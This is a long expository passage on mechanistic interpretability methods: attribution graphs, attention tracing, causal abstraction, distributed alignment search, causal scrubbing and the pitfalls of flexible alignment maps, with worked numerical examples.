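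Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the graphs, because models often strengthen the same information over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features in the first layer. The shorter graph may be wrong, because Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other in the per-layer version, and the CLT graph omits this interaction even if the model really works that way.

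The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average, and left about 11.5% of the MLP outputs unexplained. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 30 million features, 235 active and 21.7% unexplained. A replacement model uses transcoders in place of the original model's MLPs. The 18-layer replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence.

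### A linear model of one prompt

A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, its normalisation denominators and the output of every MLP.
2. Put the transcoder's output in place of each MLP's output.
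3. Add back the difference between the two as a constant, called an error node, at every layer and position.
4. Keep the recorded attention patterns and denominators fixed.

The error nodes guarantee that the local model's output exactly matches the original model's on this prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

The only nonlinearities left are the thresholds of the features, so the input to each feature is a sum. If a source $s$ has activation $a_s$, its edge to a target $t$ is

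$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell} \left(d_s^{\ell}\right)^\top J^{\ell}_{s \to t}\; e_t.$$

Here $d_s^{\ell}$ is the direction the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J$ adds up every route between them through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The sum runs over the layers from the source up to the target.

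Consider an invented example with three features and a stream of two dimensions. The target, "say D", reads the direction (3, 1) at the last token. A "Digital" feature, with activation 2, writes (1, 0) at an earlier token, and a head that gives that token half its attention carries the vector forward unchanged. The weight is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A third feature, "end of sentence", has activation 1 and writes (0, −1) at the last token itself, so its weight is −1. The transcoder's error there is the vector (0.1, 0.2), which contributes 0.3 + 0.2. Leaving out the token embeddings, the target's input is:

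| Source | Activation × weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Digital" | 2 × 1.5 | 3.0 |
| "End of sentence" | 1 × (−1) | −1.0 |
| Error | | 0.5 |
| Bias | | −0.8 |
| Total | | 1.7 |

If the target's threshold is 1, its activation is 1.7. Without "Digital", its input would be −1.3 and it would switch off. In the real model, removing "Digital" might also change how strongly the head attends to that token. The graph treats the 0.5 as a constant, so it cannot predict that change.

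### Pruning and supernodes

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. In the example, "Digital" gets 67% of the target's input, "end of sentence" 22% and the error 11%. The influence of one node on another is the product of these shares along a path, added up over all paths. If $M$ is the matrix of shares, the total is

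$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I.$$

Pruning keeps the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. For one acronym prompt, the default 80% node threshold left 55 nodes, while a 95% threshold left 236 and accounted for noticeably more of the computation.

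Dozens of nodes are still hard to read, so a researcher groups those with similar roles into supernodes. For example, when the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features active on "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researcher groups the three into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering, but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. *ADAG* (2026) proposes comparing features by how much of their activation comes from each input token and how much they contribute to each output.

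The published diagrams usually show only some of these supernodes. They often omit necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem", so Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour a diagram explains.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has parallel paths that meet near the output. One path computes the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a lookup feature for that pair of endings, which activates "the sum ends in 5". Another path uses the approximate sizes of the two numbers to activate "the sum is near 92". These two sum features together activate a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model answers 95.

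The lookup features are there for a mathematical reason. With attention fixed, a feature's input is one number that depends on the first operand plus another that depends on the second. If $f(x, y)$ is the input for $x + y$, then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature computed directly from the operands can be active for exactly the pairs that sum to 5, so the model needs an intermediate step.

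To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues changed feature activations in the original model. They set each supernode to the negative of its normal value and measured the later supernodes and the answer.

| Supernode set to its negative | Result |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | Last-digit path suppressed, rough-size path mostly intact, answer 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | Answer 91 |
| Lookup feature for 6 and 9 | Probability spread over a range of about 5 numbers |
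| Sum ends in 95 | Probability spread over a wider range |
| Rough size of either number | Rough-size path suppressed, last-digit path intact |

The separation of the two paths is good evidence for the graph. The exact wrong answers are harder to explain. An answer of 98 would make sense if the model had added 9 to 9, but the same reasoning predicts 92 in the second row, where the model answered 91.

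When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, which does not appear in the graph. The graph's paths look more like the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues reported, except that here the heuristics feed into one another. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "graph of heuristics".

### How closely the graphs match the model

Some of the agreement in such experiments is automatic. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so Ameisen and colleagues fixed the altered MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers. After that range they let the model run normally, except for its attention patterns, which they also held fixed. Within the range, the altered feature's direct edges have to show the predicted effects. The informative results come further along, when one feature changes a second and the second changes a third. The researchers also used large changes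 and usually reported the range with the greatest effect, which makes the tests lenient.

They published several broader measures as well:

- The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than errors. It was 0.80 for one example graph built with the CLT and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders.
- The replacement score counts only influence that travels from the prompt to the output without starting at an error node. For the same example, it was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders.
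- Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first on the second.
- When the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The match got much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the effects.

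A rank correlation ignores size, so 0.72 is compatible with the last result. The direct effects that the method guarantees probably also raise the correlation.

Errors can make a graph useless. When a prompt asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Lindsey and colleagues could not trace what had triggered the model's refusal. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

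### The graph as a language

An attribution graph has some features of a formal language. Its nodes are typed, its edges are numerical, and software can check that the edges, error and bias sum to the expected value. Each node refers to a specific direction at a specific layer and position, so the graph already includes the alignment map.

The labels have no such definition. A person reads examples of text on which a feature is active and writes a phrase, and the graph would be the same if the phrase were wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled the lookup feature for 6 and 9 as "the sum ends in 5", because of the text that tended to follow it. They could correct this by plotting the feature over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Features for most other subjects, such as "harmful request", can't be checked so completely.

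Unlike a D-RASP program, an attribution graph has no variables that range over positions, so a longer prompt needs a new graph. It also has no loops or conditions. Because it lists only active features, it can miss effects caused by a feature being inactive. For example, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, familiar names suppress "can't answer" features that are active by default. The researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" to see this.

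The most serious gap in attribution graphs is that they don't explain why attention heads attend to a particular token, because their construction freezes the attention patterns. For example, Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges from the first "Sally" to the output, which show what the heads copied but not why they attended to it. Elhage and colleagues had explained that step of the induction circuit in 2021, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph is a kind of step backward.

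### Tracing attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in part of this gap. They multiply out a head's attention score, as the translation to D-RASP does, but write each stream as a sum of sparse features, a bias and an error. If $W_{QK}$ is the product of the head's query and key matrices, the term for query feature $i$ and key feature $j$, with activations $z_i$ and $z_j$ and directions $D_i$ and $D_j$, is

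$$z_i\, z_j\; D_i^\top W_{QK}\, D_j.$$

These terms add up to the score, just as the edges into a feature add up to its input. There are many of them, since a hundred active features at each position make 10,000 pairs for a single head.

The graph must also record which heads mediate each edge. The number of paths through heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. However, effects through the MLPs are then no longer linear, and transcoders were used to make them linear.

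In the "Aunt Sally" example, the method recovers both steps of induction. At the first "Sally", heads match a "first name" query with a "title before a name" key and copy "Aunt" forward. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Reducing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", only in those heads' attention computation, made the model predict common aunts' names instead of repeating "Sally".

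The textbook account needs revising for this model because the previous-token step seems to depend partly on meaning, since the token for a first name attends to a title. Kamath and colleagues did not study the role of position, which must matter when a text mentions several aunts. They also had to alter 3% to 10% of all heads, perhaps because later heads compensated for the change, as backup name movers do in the indirect-object circuit.

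The same method revealed a mechanism that nobody had hypothesised. When Claude judges whether a banana is yellow, one set of attention heads attends strongly if the stated colour fits the fruit, and another set does so if it doesn't. Claude does not seem to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated colour. Substituting "red" for "yellow" in the heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no.

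The decomposition explains attention scores, but the attention pattern also depends on how positions compete with each other. A full explanation of why a head attended to "Sally" would include why it did not attend to other positions, and the researchers still look for such inhibitory effects by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) offers a different way to find the features that drive attention, and reports how much of each score those features leave unexplained.

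Changing the model may be easier. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a finished model further so that most of its attention connections have no effect. Across ten graphs, 90% of the attribution came from 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2.

### Graphs that hold across prompts

Part of every edge is the same on all prompts. Without attention, the weight between two CLT features is the dot product of what one writes and what the other reads, which researchers can compute from the transcoder alone. Ameisen and colleagues hoped to use these virtual weights as a general wiring diagram. But millions of features share the residual stream, so their directions overlap, and many pairs with large weights are never active together. Even many of the most extreme positive weights linked features that were never active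 together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

The researchers corrected for this by scaling each virtual weight $V_{st}$ by how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

$$V_{st} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}.$$

With the correction, many more of the top connections made sense for a feature that promotes the names of games. But the correction introduces its own bias, because it gives a connection zero weight if the two features are never active together, even when the reason is that one reliably keeps the other switched off. It can also rank a tiny weight highly just because the two features are often active together.

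The diagram worked better when restricted to one subject. Among the features active on two-digit sums, most connections were interpretable. For example, "say a number ending in 5" received input from lookup features such as those for 6 and 9 and for 7 and 8. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model also used the lookup feature for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped the model predict the year 1995. When they replaced it with the lookup feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

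They also tested whether features could be reused by moving them between prompts. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph shows one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

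Comparing whole graphs is harder. Researchers graphed three prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features that they placed in multilingual supernodes, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs. Feature splitting adds to the problem. On twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", no single feature was active every time. Two graphs can therefore describe the same mechanism but share few nodes, and the supernodes that would reveal the match have to be drawn by hand.

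*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) keeps to one context but builds graphs over the turns of a conversation instead of its tokens. In one test, it measured how much each paragraph of a system prompt contributed to an answer. In every case, the relevant paragraph's share was larger than it was for a neutral question.

### Models that read and generate images

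The method also applies to other transformers, though the evidence so far is weaker for models that read images. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained per-layer transcoders for Google's Gemma-3-4B and built graphs with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library. They showed the model a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet", suppressed the visual features for Mars, and activated Earth features taken from a second graph. The later features and the answer changed to match Earth.

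However, they ran these experiments on the model with transcoders in place, so the swap is evidence about that replacement model more than about Gemma itself. They judged the results by eye and give no correlation to compare with Anthropic's 0.72. They attribute the lack of numbers to the human effort each circuit takes. Working out what roughly 1,000 features in a single graph respond to also took 20 hours on an H100, a high-end AI processor.

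Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, provide better measurements for FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion model that turns random noise into an image in four steps. It processes the prompt and the image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. Each graph explains the input to one feature at one step, and the features account for much more of that input in the text stream than in the image stream:

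| Measure | Image features | Text features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the target's input from features, after pruning | 46% | 84% |
| Average gap between the edges' total and the target's input, after pruning | 12.4% | 9.1% |

For image features, error nodes accounted for another 30% of the input. Some of that is transcoder error, and the rest comes from features that the software found but did not trace further because it had reached its limit.

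Across 30 targets, the graphs' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.658 with the effects of ablation in the original model when the software traced up to 500 nodes. Raising the limit to 1,500 nodes increased the correlation slightly, to 0.691, and roughly doubled the size of the pruned graphs, from 317 nodes to 652. These correlations are close to the 0.72 for language models, but the models and sampling differ too much to support a ranking.

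An image has 1,024 positions, so a graph with a node for each feature at each position is enormous. Mazur and colleagues sum a feature's edges over all positions and store a map of where the feature was active. One node can then represent "red" anywhere in the picture, which is a small step towards variables over positions. The sum can hide a feature that helps at one position and hurts at another, and the activity map doesn't restore that information.

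The graphs also predicted when and where to intervene. The text stream's average share of the attribution fell from 90% at the first step to 5% at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of images, but suppressing them during the last two removed it from none.

In another test, the model tended to paint objects in their usual red even when the prompt asked for another colour, as in "white stop sign". Mazur and colleagues suppressed the "red" feature together with three others, chosen by different methods, and had an annotator label the images without knowing which method had been used. When the three features came from the graph, 82% of images had the requested colour, compared with 77% when they were features often active alongside "red", a difference that was not statistically significant. Suppressing the features from the graph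 destroyed the object in 14% of images, compared with 22% for the features often active alongside "red".

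## Causal abstraction: high-level models with a map to the network

An attribution graph has exact edges, but a person guesses the labels for its nodes, and the format includes no way to check whether a label such as "the sum ends in 5" is true. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a label is true. A researcher writes a small model with named variables and states which part of the network corresponds to each one. This description is true if changing those parts of the network has the effects the small model predicts.

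The theory began outside machine learning. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (Zhang, 2024) traces it to a 2017 paper by Rubenstein and colleagues, who started from a puzzle about cholesterol. In experiments, raising total cholesterol seemed to increase the risk of heart disease in some cases and reduce it in others. Total cholesterol combines two kinds with different effects, so the result of changing it depends on which kind changes. This makes it a poor variable for a causal model. Beckers and Halpern later defined causal abstraction itself, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) extended the theory to concepts that a network represents across overlapping sets of neurons.

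### Two models and a map between them

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a function that computes each variable from the others. An intervention replaces some of these functions with constants. A neural network fits this definition, with neurons as variables, and so does a short algorithm.

Take a network that adds three numbers, and the hypothesis that it first stores the sum of two of them. The high-level model is

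$$S = a + b, \qquad R = c, \qquad T = S + R.$$

Suppose the network has two hidden neurons, $h_1 = a + b$ and $h_2 = c$, and outputs $y = h_1 + h_2$. An alignment map pairs $S$ with $h_1$, $R$ with $h_2$ and $T$ with $y$. In general, the map assigns each high-level variable its own group of neurons and a function that translates the group's activations into a value of the variable. Neurons that correspond to no high-level variable go into a leftover group.

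Let $L$ be the network, $H$ the high-level model and $\tau$ the translation from network states to values in $H$. An intervention $I$ on the network corresponds to an intervention $\omega(I)$ on $H$. Geiger and colleagues require that

$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(L_I)\big) = \text{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(I)}\big),$$

where "Solve" means running the model and recording every variable. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must equal translating the intervention and then running $H$. On the input (1, 2, 3), for example, setting $h_1$ to 9 gives $y = 12$. Setting $S$ to 9 in the high-level model gives $T = 12$, so the two routes agree.

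This condition is much stricter than matching outputs, and it is easy to miss a violation. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers by computing

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)\big).$$

They simplify it to a model that checks whether $x_1$ is at least $x_2$ and outputs $x_1$ if so and $x_2$ if not, and present the result as an abstraction. The simplified model gives the right output on every input. But if the first two neurons' values from a run on (4, 1) are inserted into a run on (1, 5), the check's result becomes "the first is larger", so the simplified model outputs 1. The network outputs (3 + 0 + 6)/2 = 4.5, because those neurons encode the size of the difference as well as its sign.

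*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that many existing definitions of causal abstraction are special cases of a single one. To describe a circuit, an abstraction must also specify which group of neurons corresponds to each high-level variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree exactly under corresponding interventions without anyone knowing where in the network each high-level variable is located.

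### Swapping values between inputs

Most values that could be forced on a neuron never occur in practice, so researchers usually take values from other inputs. In this method, called an interchange intervention, they run the network on a source input and copy the activations aligned with one high-level variable into a run on the base input, replacing the corresponding activations there.

With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the source gives $S = 9$, so the high-level model predicts 9 + 3 = 12. Swapping $h_1$ in the network also produces 12.

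One successful trial is weak evidence that an alignment is correct. Suppose a different network has hidden neurons that hold $a$ and $b + c$, and a researcher wrongly aligns $S$ with the second neuron. That neuron's value on the source is 11, and the first neuron still holds 1 from the base, so the output is again 12. The wrong alignment passes the test because $a$ and $c$ both rise by 3 from the base to the source. If the source is (4, 5, 7) instead, the network outputs 13 while the model still predicts 12.

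Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of trials in which the network's output matches the high-level prediction:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{trials where the outputs agree}}{\text{all trials}}.$$

If every input is a random digit from 0 to 9, the wrong alignment above scores 6.7% and the right one for the first network scores 100%. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the base and source pairs were selected.

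### Learning where a variable is stored

A network need not give $S$ a neuron of its own. Suppose it computes

$$h_1 = 0.6S - 0.8c, \qquad h_2 = 0.8S + 0.6c, \qquad y = -0.2h_1 + 1.4h_2.$$

It still adds correctly, but swapping $h_1$ between the same base and source gives 5.76, and swapping $h_2$ gives 15.24. The sum lies along the direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. To swap only the part of the hidden state along that direction, compute

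$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(u \cdot h_{\text{source}} - u \cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)\,u.$$

The base state is (−0.6, 4.2), which has a component of 3 along $u$, and the source state has a component of 9. The new state is (3, 9), and the output is 12.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by gradient descent. The researcher chooses a high-level model, a layer and the number of dimensions to allow for each variable. The search then works as follows:

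1. Start with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations.
2. For a base and a source, rotate both hidden states, swap the coordinates reserved for the variable, and rotate back.
3. Run the rest of the network and compare its output with the high-level model's prediction.
4. Adjust the rotation to reduce the error, leaving the network's own weights alone.
5. After many pairs, measure IIA on pairs that training did not use.

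Zhang describes how Wu and colleagues scaled this up in 2023 to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model. On a simple numerical reasoning task, they found parts of the model's activations that matched the true/false variables of a hypothesised algorithm, and the match held when the inputs and context changed.

The method can also follow a mechanism through training. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) used the indirect-object task to study Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. Their high-level model has one inner variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and it outputs the name that the second clause has not yet used. In the 410-million-parameter model, DAS came close to a perfect match only at the end of training. Its accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, as it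 should if DAS is detecting a learned mechanism. However, the high-level model is very coarse, with one variable covering what the duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name-mover heads do in GPT-2 small.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention tests whether the output changes as predicted, while Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests whether the output stays the same when activations change in ways that shouldn't matter.

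A hypothesis in this language has three parts. The first is a computational graph of the network, which the researcher may rewrite into an equivalent but more convenient form. The second is an interpretation graph, whose nodes compute things a person can name. The third is a correspondence that assigns each interpretation node to a network node. Unlike an alignment map, the correspondence does not specify how to translate activations into values.

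The algorithm starts at the output and works backward. At each node the hypothesis marks as important, it randomly picks another input for which the interpretation gives that node the same value, and uses the node's activation from that input. Every other node gets its activation from an unrelated input.

In the addition example, the base (1, 2, 3) has $S = 3$ and $R = 3$. The algorithm might compute $h_1$ on (0, 3, 8) and $h_2$ on (7, 7, 3), and the output stays at 3 + 3 = 6. If the neurons instead hold $a$ and $b + c$, the same swaps give 0 + 10 = 10, and the hypothesis fails. The algorithm makes all the replacements at once. In Redwood Research's test on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, a single run combined activations from up to 51 inputs.

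A researcher who calls a component irrelevant usually means that its activation carries no useful information about the current input. Replacing that activation with one from another input tests this claim better than setting it to zero, because the replacement removes any such information but keeps the component within its normal range.

### The induction story under scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing: Results on Induction Heads* applies the method to a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. The researchers chose text ending in tokens after which induction tends to help. The model's loss on this text was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received unrelated text. The researchers score each hypothesis by how much of that 0.053 gap it recovers.

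The standard story makes a separate claim about each input to the induction heads. Their queries come only from the current token, their keys only from what the previous-token head copied, and the values they copy only from the token they attend to. Testing all three claims together recovered 35% of the gap, which leaves the loss at about 0.194. The researchers then relaxed the story in stages:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
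|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard story | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also allow the average effect of every first-layer head on the tokens in question | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also run the previous-token head and three same-token heads normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| As in the third row, but treat the three same-token heads as if they attended only to the current token when forming queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

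The same-token heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. All copies have the same embedding, so attending to them has nearly the same effect as attending to the current token, and the last hypothesis uses this fact. It scores lower than the one before it but says more about what the heads do, so the researchers preferred it. (Their introduction gives a final figure of 89%, which matches neither of the last two rows.)

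The standard account is weakest on the query, because in this model the induction head also uses the tokens just before the current one. The head may respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match earlier text, as when "D" and "urs" have both appeared before and the model must predict "ley".

The percentages are easy to misread because they aren't true fractions and can fall below zero or exceed 100%. In the parentheses study, a hypothesis that recovered 72% of the performance had a loss of 1.22, while a model that always gave the same probabilities would have had a loss of 0.57. The original network was so confident that the scale's zero point was a much higher loss than blind guessing would give.

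Scrubbing can also pass a false hypothesis. It checks only which inputs a node treats alike, so it can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. Omitting a component that works against the behaviour from the hypothesis can raise the score, as it could with the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit. Scrubbing swaps activations only between inputs with exactly equal values, so it is awkward for continuous quantities such as the number of characters in a line.

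Buck Shlegeris, one of the metric's creators, later wrote that he still considered it the most reasonable one by a large margin, but wished the group had never tried to produce faithful explanations. He doubts that anyone can produce very faithful ones for models beyond toy size. The induction results support a weaker conclusion, that the familiar account was badly incomplete and that a few named corrections could recover most of what it missed. The researchers did not describe in detail the exploratory work behind those corrections, so it is largely unclear how hard they were to find.

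### With a free enough map, anything fits

DAS restricts the alignment map to rotations, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof relies on assumptions they consider reasonable. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Different inputs must produce different hidden states, every output must be reachable from every layer, and the network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

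The idea behind the proof is that if no two inputs share a hidden state, a sufficiently flexible map can recover the input from the state, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and return a hidden state that makes the network produce that output. The network then only has to output an answer that the map has already computed.

Maps like this can be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models learn the indirect-object task, yet the maps reached 100% IIA even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. On a smaller network that compares pairs of objects, rotations found the algorithm's variables in the early layers but not in the third. Non-linear maps found them almost perfectly in every layer, so the variables' apparent location depended on the type of map used.

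Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who use only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores along curves, as Llama seems to store the days of the week. If they allow non-linear maps, they may find variables that aren't in the network, and there is no accepted limit on how complex a map can be.

### Several descriptions of one network

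Restricting the map does not leave a single answer either. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues, which showed that many algorithms can align with the same network. For example, suppose a network keeps $a$, $b$ and $c$ in three separate neurons and adds them all at the output. To test the hypothesis that it first adds $a$ and $b$ to get $S$, group the first two neurons and let $S$ be their total. Replacing the pair's values from the input (1, 2, 3) with those from (4, 5, 6) gives (4, 5, 3) and an output of 12, as the hypothesis predicts. The commuting condition holds exactly for every other intervention too. It also holds for models that first add $b$ and $c$, or $a$ and $c$, although the network adds all three numbers at once.

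Linear maps can also create a connection that the network lacks. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe how. Suppose one coordinate, $g$, is −1 in sentences about a man and 1 in sentences about a woman, and the network never uses it to choose a verb. Another, $n$, makes the next verb singular when negative and plural when positive, and equals −1 in all these sentences. Now describe the same states with the coordinates

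$$z_1 = g, \qquad z_2 = n - g.$$

Copying $z_1$ from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, while holding $z_2$ at 0, changes $n$ from −1 to 1. The verb becomes plural, so gender appears to control number.

The researchers found such a "parasite feature" in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They then found one in Llama-3.1-8B that a researcher could easily have believed in. The model adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and a natural hypothesis is that it stores whether to carry a 1. If so, replacing that variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find this variable, but the slightly more flexible maps could.

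The model did not seem to use the carry signal the researchers found. Removing the two dimensions involved left accuracy at 98.8%, close to the 99.1% after removing two random dimensions. The researchers acknowledge that later layers might have compensated, so this is strong evidence but not proof. They also used the signal to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry variable should not allow.

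### Ways to limit the problem

The simplest response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do store some that way. Rotations may therefore miss less than the dilemma suggests. But *Parasite Features* proves that even rotations can produce spurious features under stricter conditions, so a simple map lowers the risk without removing it.

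A second check is whether the map works on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, IIA was low, as one would expect from a lookup table. This check detects memorisation but not parasite features, which worked on held-out test sentences because the two directions involved are real and general. Removing the subspace is a more informative test for parasite features.

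One can also accept that a network has several correct descriptions. In the three-neuron example, each rival model correctly predicts what its interventions do, and the mistake is to read "first" as a claim about the order of operations. This reply works when the descriptions make compatible predictions, but it can't justify a map that finds the indirect-object algorithm in random weights. More than one alignment map may fit even when both models are fixed, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes, so a description is incomplete without its map.

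### Testing the tests

It is hard to check on language models whether a metric separates good descriptions from bad ones, because nobody knows the right description. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests more than thirty metrics on ten systems with accepted explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, the MOS 6502 processor and a sorting transformer compiled with Tracr. For each system, the researchers wrote the alignment by hand and added broken versions.

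Metrics that only compare outputs or measure what information a system contains did not reliably separate valid descriptions from invalid ones. Metrics based on causal abstraction did best, but interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) detected only two of six deliberately subtle failures. IIA measures only the output and does not intervene on the parts of the system that the description leaves out.

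Méloux and colleagues propose the causal abstraction error (CAE), which averages the difference between the two sides of the commuting condition:

$$\text{CAE} = \mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(\text{high-level result},\ \text{translated low-level result}\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ measures the difference, and the average is over randomly chosen interventions. Some of these add noise to the leftover group, and the noise should have no effect if those parts are irrelevant. CAE detected all six failures, while a version without the added noise missed two.

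About 30 interventions were enough for most systems, but rare errors took more to find. One wrong description of the sorting transformer failed only when the first token was the smallest, so the number of trials needed grew in proportion to the length of the input. A single score doesn't establish what a given number of trials guarantees, which is a statistical question.

The benchmark has only one transformer, whose weights came from a compiler, so the benchmark provides little evidence about superposition. CAE also takes the alignment map as given, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a contrived map can still pass.

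### From a definition to a language

Causal abstraction defines precisely what it means for a description to hold of a network. Such a claim requires a high-level model, an alignment map between the model and the network, and a stated set of inputs and interventions. It comes with a measure of how far the model and the network disagree. Geiger and colleagues show that ablation, activation steering and sparse autoencoders fit this framework, so results from different methods can at least be stated in common terms.

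For induction, the high-level model could store the previous token in a variable at each position. In a text of the form A B … C D … A, the model predicts B. If an experimenter swaps the stored values at B and D, so that D now appears to follow A, the prediction should change to D. The claim "this head copies" can't be tested this way until someone specifies what to swap and where.

Causal abstraction does not specify a notation for the high-level model. The function for $S$ could be a line of Python, a table or a formula, and a causal model with one variable per position covers only texts of one length. A RASP program could serve as the notation, because the same few lines generate a causal model for any length. D-RASP comes closest to describing both the high-level model and its map to the network, since its matrices already serve as an alignment map. However, Huang and colleagues compared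 only their programs' outputs with the networks' outputs. Interchange interventions on the programs' variables would test whether the intermediate steps also match.

The theory also does not provide hypotheses. DAS can look for a carry variable only after someone has thought of carrying. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, because researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss real structure. Attribution graphs and decompiled programs could suggest hypotheses. For instance, a researcher would be unlikely to think of Claude's two-path method of adding 36 and 59 in advance.

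## Probabilistic programs and belief states

The causal models described so far give one output for each input, whereas a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It is trained to get those probabilities right, so it makes sense to try describing it in a language with randomness built in. A probabilistic program is code that can draw random values and be conditioned on observations, which means inferring which random values were likely given those observations.

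This one describes text that comes from a source with two hidden states:

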